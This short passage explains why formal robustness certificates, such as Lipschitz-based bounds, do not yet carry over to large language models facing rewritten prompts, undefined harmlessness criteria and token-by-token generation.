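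No comparable guarantee appears to exist for a current large language model. Size is only part of the problem, since Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification has reached models with billions of parameters. An attacker can rewrite a whole prompt, so a certificate covering only synonyms or small numerical changes would miss most attacks. It is also unclear what to prove, because a classifier is robust if one score stays above the others, but no such formula defines whether a long answer is harmless. The model also generates its answer one piece at a time and feeds each piece back in, so a proof about the whole answer would have to cover many runs of the network.
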